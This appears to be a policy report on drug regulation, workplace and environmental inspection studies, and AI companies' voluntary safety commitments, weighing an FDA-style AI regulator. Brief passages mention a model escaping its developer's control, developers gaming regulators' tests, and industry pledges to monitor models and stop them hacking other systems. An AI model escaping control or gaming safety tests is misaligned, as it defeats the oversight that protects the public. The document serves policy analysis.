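In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to estimate how stricter approval affected the number of new drugs. He counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with a chemical formula that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the 1962 amendments, he used data from before 1962 to relate new drugs to prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. His model predicted about 41 a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole fall to the amendments.

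According to Seidman, Peltzman estimated that the law saved consumers about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs but cost them $300–400 million in lost drugs and information, and another $50 million because of weaker competition. Peltzman put the net loss at the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

Critics replied that the decline had started before the law took effect and had also happened in other countries. In Peltzman's data, new drugs fell from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. He attributed that earlier fall to market conditions, but he fitted his model to only 15 years of data. However, the United States introduced 13% more new drugs than Britain in 1960–61 and 48% fewer in 1966–71. The law probably caused a substantial part of the decline, though not all of it.

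The value of the missing drugs is harder to estimate. Peltzman reasoned that if a new drug didn't work as well as doctors had believed, its sales would drop as they found out. He found little sign of this and concluded that people had wasted little money on ineffective drugs. But the amendments also required the FDA to re-examine every drug it had cleared since 1938, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Many of these had sold for years, so steady sales were poor evidence that a drug worked.

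*Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of the 2020 Covid-19 vaccines had unprecedented net benefits. The main vaccines still went through randomised trials with tens of thousands of volunteers. Companies and governments saved time, at great expense, by doing in parallel what they usually do in sequence, such as building factories before the trial results were in.

### Fees, deadlines and capture

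In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies for reviewing their applications. In return, the FDA promised to meet deadlines. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites an estimate that these fees pay for 65% of the FDA's work. The FDA negotiates the terms with the industry every five years and reports to companies on how it spent the money and whether it met its deadlines. AI Now, a research group critical of the technology industry, thinks this weakens the FDA and gives companies leverage over it.

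*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a review deadline with drugs it approved at other times. For the drugs approved just before a deadline, the odds that a company later withdrew the drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high, and the odds of a later warning of the most serious kind were 4.4 times as high.

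Withdrawals are rare, so the first estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA officials also disputed some of the data. The researchers made corrections but maintained that last-minute approvals had more safety problems. Difficult cases may take longer to decide, which would explain part of the pattern. But the comparison group included drugs that the FDA approved after their deadlines, so this probably doesn't explain all of it.

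The fees do not prove capture under Carpenter and Moss's test. The money paid for more reviewers, and many patients wanted faster decisions as much as the companies did. The 2008 study is better evidence about deadlines than about fees, and deadlines could cause the same trouble at a fully taxpayer-funded regulator. An AI regulator with 30 days to examine each model might approve doubtful ones just before the deadline.

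### Vioxx and the limits of approval

In 1999 the FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller from Merck that was easier on the stomach than older drugs. The next year, a trial of about 8,000 patients found several times as many heart attacks among people taking Vioxx as among people taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The FDA and Merck did not add the finding to the label until April 2002.

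Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004 after a longer trial found that about 1.5 in every 100 patients taking it had a heart attack, stroke or similar event each year, compared with 0.8 in every 100 on a placebo. About 20 million Americans had taken the drug. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

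Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor whose patient had one would have had little reason to suspect the painkiller. Only a large comparison could reveal the danger. The FDA could refuse to approve a drug that lacked evidence, but it had little power to order new trials or label changes once Vioxx was on sale. Congress expanded both powers in 2007.

AI Now concludes from the FDA's record that a regulator is strongest just before a product goes on sale, when the company needs its permission. An AI regulator would need strong powers after release too, because users keep finding new things a model can do.

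### What AIDS activists changed

In the 1980s, people with AIDS accused the FDA of delaying useful drugs. The FDA approved the first AIDS drug, AZT, in 1987 after a trial of 282 patients in which 19 people on the placebo died, compared with one on AZT. The trial showed clearly that AZT helped in the short term, but activists objected to giving dying people a placebo. Some participants had their pills analysed to find out what they were taking, or shared them with others, which made the results less reliable.

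In October 1988 more than 1,000 protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland, and police arrested about 180 of them. Members of the protest group ACT UP had also taught themselves how trials work, and they proposed comparing new drugs with existing treatments, admitting people whom researchers had excluded, and giving unapproved drugs to patients who could not join a trial. Officials accepted much of this, and from 1989 thousands of patients received the drug ddI outside its trials. Activists also won seats on the committees that planned federally funded AIDS research, moving from protest towards partnership on Arnstein's ladder.

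In 1992 the FDA created accelerated approval for drugs against serious illnesses. A company could win approval by showing that a drug improved an indirect measure, such as the number of certain immune cells, if that measure was reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company then had to run further trials to confirm the benefit. Several HIV drugs reached patients sooner this way. American AIDS deaths fell by more than half between 1995 and 1997 as combinations of new drugs came into use, though faster approval explains only part of the decline.

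The record in cancer is weaker. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from the FDA between 2013 and 2017. More than five years later, trials had confirmed a clinical benefit for only 20. Unhelpful drugs can also remain on sale for years. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023.

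Some activists saw this danger too. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which former ACT UP members had founded, asked the FDA to require a larger trial before it approved saquinavir, a new HIV drug. Other activists were furious. Even people with the same disease disagreed about how much evidence to wait for, so no single patient representative could have spoken for them all.

### How often the FDA follows its advisers

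The FDA can also ask an advisory committee about a decision, usually at a public meeting. Most members are medical and scientific experts, but some represent patients, consumers and industry. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers 409 meetings between 2010 and 2021. The FDA's eventual action matched 88% of the votes that could be compared with a decision. It approved 97% of the new drugs that committees voted for and 33% of those they voted against.

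This does not prove that the committees changed the FDA's decisions, since the advisers may often have agreed with what it already planned. Some approvals after a vote against were reasonable because new evidence had arrived. The median time from vote to approval was 700 days after a vote against, compared with 74 days after a vote in favour. But the FDA rarely asked the committee to look at the new evidence.

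The FDA also chooses when to consult its advisory committees. It held 50 committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021, the year it approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm despite a nearly unanimous committee vote against it. The committees make it embarrassing for the FDA to ignore good advice, but they cannot prevent the FDA from doing so. An AI regulator's advisers would have more influence if the law required the regulator to consult them on every frontier model and to publish its reasons for disagreeing with them.

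### Should AI have an FDA?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he favoured creating an agency that could license the most capable AI systems and revoke those licences. The Ada Lovelace Institute also recommends pre-market approval for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products are built. It argues that these models are at least as complex and novel as the riskiest medical devices, and may be as dangerous.

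Requiring approval could also produce knowledge that the market does not. AI Now points out that companies learned much of what they know about how drugs work because the FDA demanded evidence. It wants AI developers to prove benefits as well as safety, since nobody can judge whether a risk is worth taking without knowing the benefits.

The two institutes disagree about what regulators should approve. AI Now thinks FDA-style checks work best on a particular application, such as software that screens job applicants, because a regulator can test whether it does its task safely. It doubts that anyone could list all the possible harms of a general model in advance. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that this is difficult but argues that by the time a thousand companies have built products on a faulty model, the fault has spread. It therefore wants regulators to approve the model itself, with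 a second check on high-risk applications. This seems the better answer for dangers such as help with biological weapons, which could come directly from the model without a separate application.

Other critics oppose approval altogether. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that AI models produce speech, and that requiring a licence for them looks like unconstitutional censorship. It proposes voluntary testing instead, with early access to powerful models for people defending computer networks. A long delay would hurt defenders if attackers got similar models elsewhere. But an approval system could grant defenders early access, much as the FDA let AIDS patients have ddI before approving it.

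Cost is another objection. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that clinical trials can cost tens of millions of dollars, which only large companies can afford, and suggests lighter rules for small developers. The regulator would also be expensive. The FDA had about 18,000 staff in 2022, though it also oversees food, medical devices and tobacco.

### What would the regulator approve?

The FDA approves a drug for an intended use, such as lowering blood pressure in adults, and weighs its benefits and harms for that use. A general AI model has no such limit, since the same model can write a poem, repair a program or explain a chemical reaction. A regulator could instead require proof that the model lacks specified dangerous capabilities, or that its safeguards keep people from using them. This would be more practical than examining every use, but it would miss any danger the regulator had not specified.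 The regulator would also have to decide which updates needed a new approval. For medical software, the FDA can approve a plan for future changes, so the company needs new approval only for changes outside the plan.

It is also unclear what should count as a trial. The three phases for a drug can take more than six years, by which time an AI model would be obsolete. Some questions suit a quicker experiment. In 2024 OpenAI asked 100 volunteers to work out steps in making a biological weapon. All of them could use the internet, and some, chosen at random, could also use GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 did slightly better, but the difference could have been due to chance. Such a trial can measure how much a model helps an ordinary user, but not how likely a determined attacker is to get around its safeguards. Drug trials also mostly endanger the volunteers, whereas a dangerous AI model could harm people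 outside the trial.

Finally, a developer can use a model inside the company long before release, for example to write code or run experiments. Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, would come too late if the model had already escaped its developer's control or been stolen. AI Now asks whether a law aimed at the AI market would cover internal systems. Thalidomide harmed American babies although it never went on sale in the United States, and Congress responded by requiring permission before human trials. The equivalent for AI would require developers to notify the regulator of large training runs, as the Ada Lovelace Institute recommends, and then to pass a safety check before their own staff could use the model.

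## Statistical studies and field trials of self-regulation, inspection and community monitoring

Between 1987 and 1996 the American chemical industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half. Its trade association launched the Responsible Care safety programme in 1989, but the association's members improved no faster than other chemical companies. Researchers could make this comparison because most chemical companies did not belong to the association. Without the comparison, the programme might well have been given much of the credit for the industry's progress.

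Researchers could compare companies that joined Responsible Care with companies that did not, which industry histories rarely make possible. But companies were not assigned to join at random, so researchers had to allow for existing differences between the two groups.

### Cover for poor performers

Responsible Care had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. A company had to have a plan for reducing waste, for instance, but could decide the size of the reduction. Each member assessed its own progress every year and sent the association the results, signed by its chief executive. One member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In the programme's first decade the association expelled nobody for falling short.

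King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They took emissions from a public federal register, weighted them by toxicity, and compared each plant with others of its size in the same branch of the industry. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members of the industry's self-regulation programme, as were large companies and those with familiar names. The researchers identified familiar names by asking business students which companies they recognised.

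Their explanation is that membership can protect companies with poor records. If outsiders cannot tell which companies are careful, these companies gain the most from looking like the others. After an accident, they can point to their membership as evidence that they followed accepted practice. More innocent explanations are that poor performers have the most to learn from better ones, and that members may have reported their emissions more honestly.

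Members also improved more slowly than non-members, after allowing for size and sector. In one of King and Lenox's models, the yearly rate of improvement after 1990 rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by only about 2 among members. When they compare each company only with itself over time, to remove lasting differences between companies, the estimate points the same way but could be due to chance, partly because few companies joined or left after 1990. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the industry as a whole had become cleaner mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

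Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate the programme's effect from the effect of which companies chose to join. They looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme. If the Louisiana plant then polluted more than similar plants elsewhere, the programme would be a likely cause. Across 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of decline.

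This method fails if Dow's engineers apply what they learn in New Jersey to the plant in Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also got different results in an earlier draft with fewer plants, where they found increases of 7–9% in toxic air pollution per employee in several models and no clear change in others. The two studies are fairly strong evidence that Responsible Care did not reduce pollution, but much weaker evidence that the program increased it.

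However, both estimates for accidents favour the programme. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. When they instead matched members' plants with similar non-members' plants, the figure was 0.66, which would be a fall of about 15% from the same starting level. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain.

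Members may have tried harder to prevent accidents because an explosion stops production and makes the news, while steady pollution seldom does either. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, AI companies in a voluntary programme might also try harder to prevent failures that embarrass them or drive away customers than harms that outsiders cannot trace to a particular model.

### What certification changed

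As the law became stricter, the share of Responsible Care that went beyond legal requirements fell from 87% in 1988 to 25% by 2002, according to the trade magazine Quality Digest. The association revised the programme, and from 2005 every member had to obtain certification from an outside body.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants before and after the introduction of third-party certification and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare enough that a study of this size could miss a modest improvement, but certification did not produce the large gains its supporters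 had hoped for.

One possible reason is that the certifiers examined management systems, and a company can have an orderly system and still pollute heavily. Another is that certification included inspections but no sanctions. King and Lenox had thought that a programme might need "informed outsiders" who could do both.

Other voluntary environmental programmes have a mixed record. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe a sharp division between researchers who find such programmes effective and those who find them useless or even harmful. Economists have disagreed about the federal 33/50 programme, which asked companies to halve their emissions of 17 toxic chemicals by 1995. *Assessing the Performance of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, a 2008 meta-analysis by Darnall and Sides, found that participants had improved no more than non-participants on average.

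An average can hide good programmes among bad ones. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members. They also tend to have impartial checks and a way to change their own rules.

### Inspections chosen by lottery

Safety inspectors often visit a workplace because someone has been hurt there. Inspected workplaces therefore look more dangerous than others, even if the inspections help. Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year whether or not an inspector comes, which can make a useless inspection look effective.

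California's workplace safety agency chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that the agency had not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% after an inspection, relative to the comparison group, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.1% to 17.7%. The cost of injuries fell by 26%, with a very wide interval from 8.3% to 51.3%. The researchers found no sign that inspections led to job losses or put companies out of business. Their estimate for sales was too imprecise to rule out a fall of 8%.

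Levine compared the study to a clinical trial, but *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, a Department of Labor review of the study, rated the evidence as moderate. The researchers did not have the list the agency had used for its lottery, so they built a comparison group by matching workplaces on industry, region and size. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the chosen workplaces they visited. In the study's favour, injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

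The same researchers later obtained data from the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) on a proper lottery for inspections, covering 13,251 dangerous workplaces between 2001 and 2010. According to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, published by Arnold Ventures, which supported the work, being chosen for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over about four years. The researchers had committed to this measure in advance. The result just missed the usual standard of statistical significance, because chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time.

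OSHA did not inspect about a fifth of the workplaces it had chosen, and it later inspected about a quarter of those it had not, so comparing the two groups understates the effect of inspections. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate that an actual inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, or roughly $1,400 for each serious injury prevented, not counting what companies spent on repairs and equipment.

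OSHA and its state partners inspect fewer than 1% of the workplaces they oversee, according to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*. Johnson and colleagues calculate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections if it had used better predictions of where inspections would help. Neither lottery study measures how much the possibility of an inspection improves safety at workplaces that inspectors never visit.

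OSHA also recognises companies with good safety systems through its Voluntary Protection Programs. Members have far fewer injuries than their industries' averages, but this comparison can mislead because a company needs a below-average injury rate to join and to stay in. Levine gave an example in testimony to Congress in 2012. Suppose 100 companies with average injury rates adopt the programme's methods, and the methods do nothing. Two years later some will have fewer injuries by luck, and only those can join. Their injury rates will have fallen since they adopted the methods, so even a comparison of trends will make the programme look successful.

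### Who pays the auditor

In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, heavily polluting factories have had to submit an environmental audit every year since 1996. Each factory originally chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator could strike off a dishonest auditor, and no audit firm could work for the same factory for more than three years in a row, but the regulator hardly checked the auditors' work.

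Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found signs that many factories were buying false reports. A proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, but factories reported paying around 24,000 on average. Auditors and factories both told the researchers that a report could be bought for as little as 10,000.

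Working with the regulator, the researchers ran a two-year trial at 473 factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central fund. In the first year the fee was 45,000 rupees per audit, whatever the auditor reported.
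3. They had engineers from independent colleges repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The engineers arrived without warning and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
4. In the second year they linked pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the researchers also re-checked factories under the old system. Auditors' readings at these factories were 29 percentage points more likely than the re-checks to show that a factory met the legal limit. The new system reduced that gap by 23 points, or about four fifths. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

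Factories under the new system also polluted less, by about 0.2 standard deviations in the version of the study published in 2013. The reduction came from the worst water polluters, which were the most likely to face an expensive penalty.

Duflo and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which an auditor loses all its future business, worth V, if the regulator catches it lying. If the chance of being caught is q, and a reputation for leniency brings in extra business worth L, a factory must pay the auditor at least qV − L more for a false report than for a truthful one.

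Suppose V is 100, L is 10, and the regulator will fine the factory 30 if the auditor reports its true pollution. If q is 5%, the extra payment is −5, so a false report is cheaper than a truthful one. This matches the low prices in Gujarat. If q rises to 50%, the extra payment is 40, which is more than the fine. The factory would then rather accept a truthful report and pay the 30, or clean up if that costs less.

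The model also implies that truthful audits reduce pollution only if the regulator acts on them. In the year before the trial, Gujarat's regulator had punished about one in ten factories by cutting off their water or electricity.

The trial's main weakness is that it tested the changes together, so it cannot show how much each one mattered. Auditors became more accurate after the bonus began, but the researchers did not assign the bonus by lottery. The central fund also paid more than most factories had, so auditors may have improved partly because they could afford to do the work properly. The trial still persuaded the regulator, and Gujarat adopted random assignment and re-checks of auditors' work in January 2015, according to 3ie, a non-profit organisation that supported the trial.

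### Government audits and village meetings

The economist Benjamin Olken tested government inspection and public participation in *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), a trial in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Villages normally had about a 4% chance of a visit from government auditors. Before building started, Olken told officials in some randomly chosen villages that auditors would certainly come. In some villages, also chosen at random, he sent out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials had to account for the money. Some invitations came with a form for anonymous comments. He assigned audits and invitations separately, so some villages received both.

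Engineers then dug samples out of the finished roads, estimated what the materials and labour should have cost, and compared this with what officials said they had spent. In villages without a guaranteed audit, a little over a quarter of the money was missing. The audits reduced the missing share by about 8 percentage points. The invitations brought more people to the meetings but made little difference to the total amount missing.

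Villagers reduced the theft of wages but not of materials. A worker knows whether he received his pay and has good reason to complain if he didn't. A shortage of gravel in a road is much harder to see, and the loss to each villager is small. Comment forms worked better when schools handed them out than when neighbourhood heads did, probably because the heads could give them to their friends.

Close to a fifth of the money still went missing where officials knew auditors were coming, and those officials gave more of the project's jobs to relatives. The trial covered one round of road building, so it could not show whether auditors who returned year after year would start taking bribes.

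A trial in Uganda gave much more encouraging results for participation. In *Power to the People* (2009), Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson studied 50 rural health clinics. For 25 of them, chosen at random, local organisations gave residents a report card on the clinic's performance and held meetings at which patients and staff agreed on improvements. After a year, people used these clinics about 20% more than the others, and deaths among children under five were 33% lower in the communities they served. In a later study with Damien de Walque, Björkman and Svensson found that meetings without report cards had no effect on care or health.

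Pia Raffler, Daniel Posner and Doug Parkerson then ran a much larger trial at 376 Ugandan clinics. In *The Weakness of Bottom-Up Accountability* (2019), they reported modest improvements in treatment and patients' satisfaction, but people did not use the clinics more and child deaths did not fall. Health care in Uganda had improved between the two trials, which may have left communities less to fix. The first trial, with only 25 clinics in each group, may also have overestimated the effect by chance. The larger trial deserves more weight, and it suggests that participation can improve a service without saving lives.

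### How far the results apply to AI

Outside checks clearly worked in California, Gujarat and Indonesia. In all three places, the checkers did not owe their jobs to the people they checked, and the government could punish any wrongdoing they found. Responsible Care's certifiers did not have that government power behind them. But the trials cannot prove that independent checks would fail without the government's power to punish, because none of them removed it.

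The benefits were real but often modest. Reducing workplace injuries by 9% is worth $3,400 a visit, but the same percentage reduction in a 5% risk of an AI disaster would leave a risk of about 4.6%, which few people would consider safe. An AI regulator could spend far more than $3,400 examining each frontier model, and might achieve more, but no trial has tested that.

Researchers could not repeat the California study with AI disasters, because there are too few companies and too few disasters. Suppose each developer had a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any year, and inspections halved it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 4,700 company-years with inspections and the same number without. With five developers in each group, the study would take more than 900 years.

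Such studies could measure the accuracy of safety tests much sooner. The main comparison in Gujarat, between an auditor's readings and a re-check, did not require anyone to be harmed. The auditors that AI companies have agreed to hire could face the same test if a regulator assigned them at random and had a second team repeat some of their work. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the system will be more like Gujarat's old one.

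Re-checks would be easier for AI in one respect, because a developer can preserve an exact copy of a model for both teams to examine. In Gujarat's final comparison, the median gap between audit and re-check was 36 days, during which a factory's pollution could change. But disagreements between AI testers would be harder to interpret. Two engineers who measure the same water at the same time should get similar results, while a skilled AI tester may draw out a dangerous ability that an honest but less skilled one missed. A regulator could measure auditors' skill directly by giving them a model with a hidden flaw and seeing who finds it.

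Gujarat also had dozens of auditors, so its regulator could have struck off a dishonest one and found another. Few organisations can audit a frontier model. If an AI regulator could not manage without one of them, its threat to ban that auditor would not be very credible.

Counting reported incidents would be a poor way to judge a new AI law. Levine and colleagues used insurance claims instead of companies' own injury records because inspections often lead companies to keep fuller records, which can show more injuries even if the workplace has become safer. A law that requires developers to report incidents could likewise raise the count even if AI became safer. Developers may also concentrate on whatever the regulator measures, just as the audited Indonesian officials stole less but hired more relatives. A developer might get very good at passing tests of whether its model helps people make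 biological weapons, but neglect a danger that has no test.

Public monitoring works better for some AI harms than others. Users can notice when a model gives bad medical advice or deletes their files, much as Indonesian workers noticed missing wages. But they can't tell from ordinary use whether a model could help someone make a weapon. To compare developers on that risk, they would need something like the Ugandan report cards. Independent testers would have to produce those report cards, and some of the most important results might be too dangerous to publish in full.

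## How AI companies have kept their voluntary safety promises

AI companies have made public safety promises since 2023, some to governments and some in their own documents. They have kept many of the promises that require little of them or also help them sell products. But four leading companies have weakened or dropped promises to stop work on a model that became too dangerous. Many other promises are hard to check because the companies hold most of the evidence.

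### Promises in Washington and Seoul

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, share information about risks, and protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run a copy). They also promised to reward outsiders who found flaws, help people recognise AI-generated images and sound, and publish their models' abilities and limits. The last two commitments were to research harms to society and work on problems such as climate change.

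According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies intended to keep these promises until regulation covered much the same issues. Congress has still not passed such regulation, and the administration never set up a way to check whether the companies complied.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made a more specific promise, which was that each would publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute says 20 organisations agreed. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) allowed them to change their approach later, as long as they told the public what had changed and why.

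Twelve developers have since published a framework, according to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026). Elon Musk's company xAI met the deadline with only a draft, made up largely of placeholders. Its fuller version came six months late, according to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which is based on the work of The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks such documents.

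### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, after a run of AI security incidents that included the Hugging Face breach in July, six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed the commitment and circulated the draft, according to news reports summarised in *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and administration officials helped to shape the text. The companies therefore had a large say in what they promised.

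The accord is one page long and has four points. Each company agrees to:

1. adopt technical controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended;
2. give its own oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into other systems;
3. have external auditors examine its work;
4. have an independent committee of its board review progress.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the text. Microsoft and Amazon did not, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the others agreed on it. Microsoft and Amazon had both made the 2023 commitments.

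The accord had no penalties and, at first, no deadlines. In early December the six companies agreed on deadlines with the White House's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
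| Say which technical safety controls it plans, and by when | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene the independent board committee | 31 January 2027 |

Stan points out that the audits themselves have no deadline. A company could do everything on the list by the end of January even if its auditor had not examined any models.

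President Trump defended the accord by arguing that outsiders would struggle to examine such complex models, and that companies would police one another because a serious failure would put their businesses at risk. In *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) also quote House Speaker Mike Johnson, who expected the companies to provide "oversight and transparency" and argued that technical change had made Congress's earlier proposals obsolete. Zuckerberg called the accord a start, and Huang saw no conflict between safety and innovation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a Cato Institute commentary, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, but thought it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

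Trump's argument resembles the reasoning behind INPO, the nuclear industry's inspectorate. But unlike INPO's members, the six AI companies have not agreed to inspect one another or to punish any that break their promises.

Critics wanted the government to do more. Alex Pascal, director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as a stopgap while Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress cannot agree on any.

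Some companies have discussed going further. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were talking about an industry body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed one in July, modelled on FINRA, the private regulator of American brokerage firms. Such a body would be much closer to INPO than the accord is, especially if it could delay a member's release.

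Companies are still making new pledges. In December several developers, this time including Microsoft, signed ten "Dumfries House Principles", which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

### Scoring the 2023 commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight 2023 commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company restricts access to its model weights to staff who need it. A company earned a point only if its own published material showed that it met the indicator by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

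The 16 companies averaged about 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had joined a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Forum members also have the most money and the most reason to publish material about frontier safety, so the gap doesn't show that the Forum made them more careful.

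Companies averaged only 17% on protecting model weights. Eleven scored zero, and even OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met only two of the three indicators. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but its company scores match only the lower figure.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps advertise them.

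A score based on public documents can understate what a company did. Except in the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence of their actions. A company with excellent security might also keep it private to avoid helping thieves. The 17% therefore measures how much companies disclosed about their security, and their actual security could be much better.

The score can also be too high. The companies did best on labelling AI-generated content, averaging 92%, partly because those that made no images or sound got the points automatically. Vague wording also helped the companies. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected.

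A checklist of safety promises can give a company the same point for poor work as for good work. In 2024 the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman gave the example of "bug bounties", payments to outsiders who report flaws, in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. Google, Microsoft and Meta had such schemes, but they excluded important safety problems, such as ways of tricking a model into helping with a crime. He thought that most companies technically met most commitments, often weakly. A checklist would also show only that OpenAI had tested its GPT-4o model, although a whistleblower told the Washington Post that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

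Even if every company had scored perfectly, the commitments might not have changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories already worked in ways that fitted the commitments. Researchers faced the same difficulty with Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety programme, because the companies that joined differed from those that stayed out.

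### Grades from a campaigning group

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers a wider range of safety practices than the White House commitments. The institute gathered public evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, and five companies also answered its questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Two Chinese developers, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, received a D−. xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ for its plans to prevent an AI catastrophe on the scale of human extinction.

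The institute campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, and its priorities influence the results. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's own questionnaire. Another is whether it endorsed a statement the institute organised in October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The experts could also choose how much weight to give each indicator.

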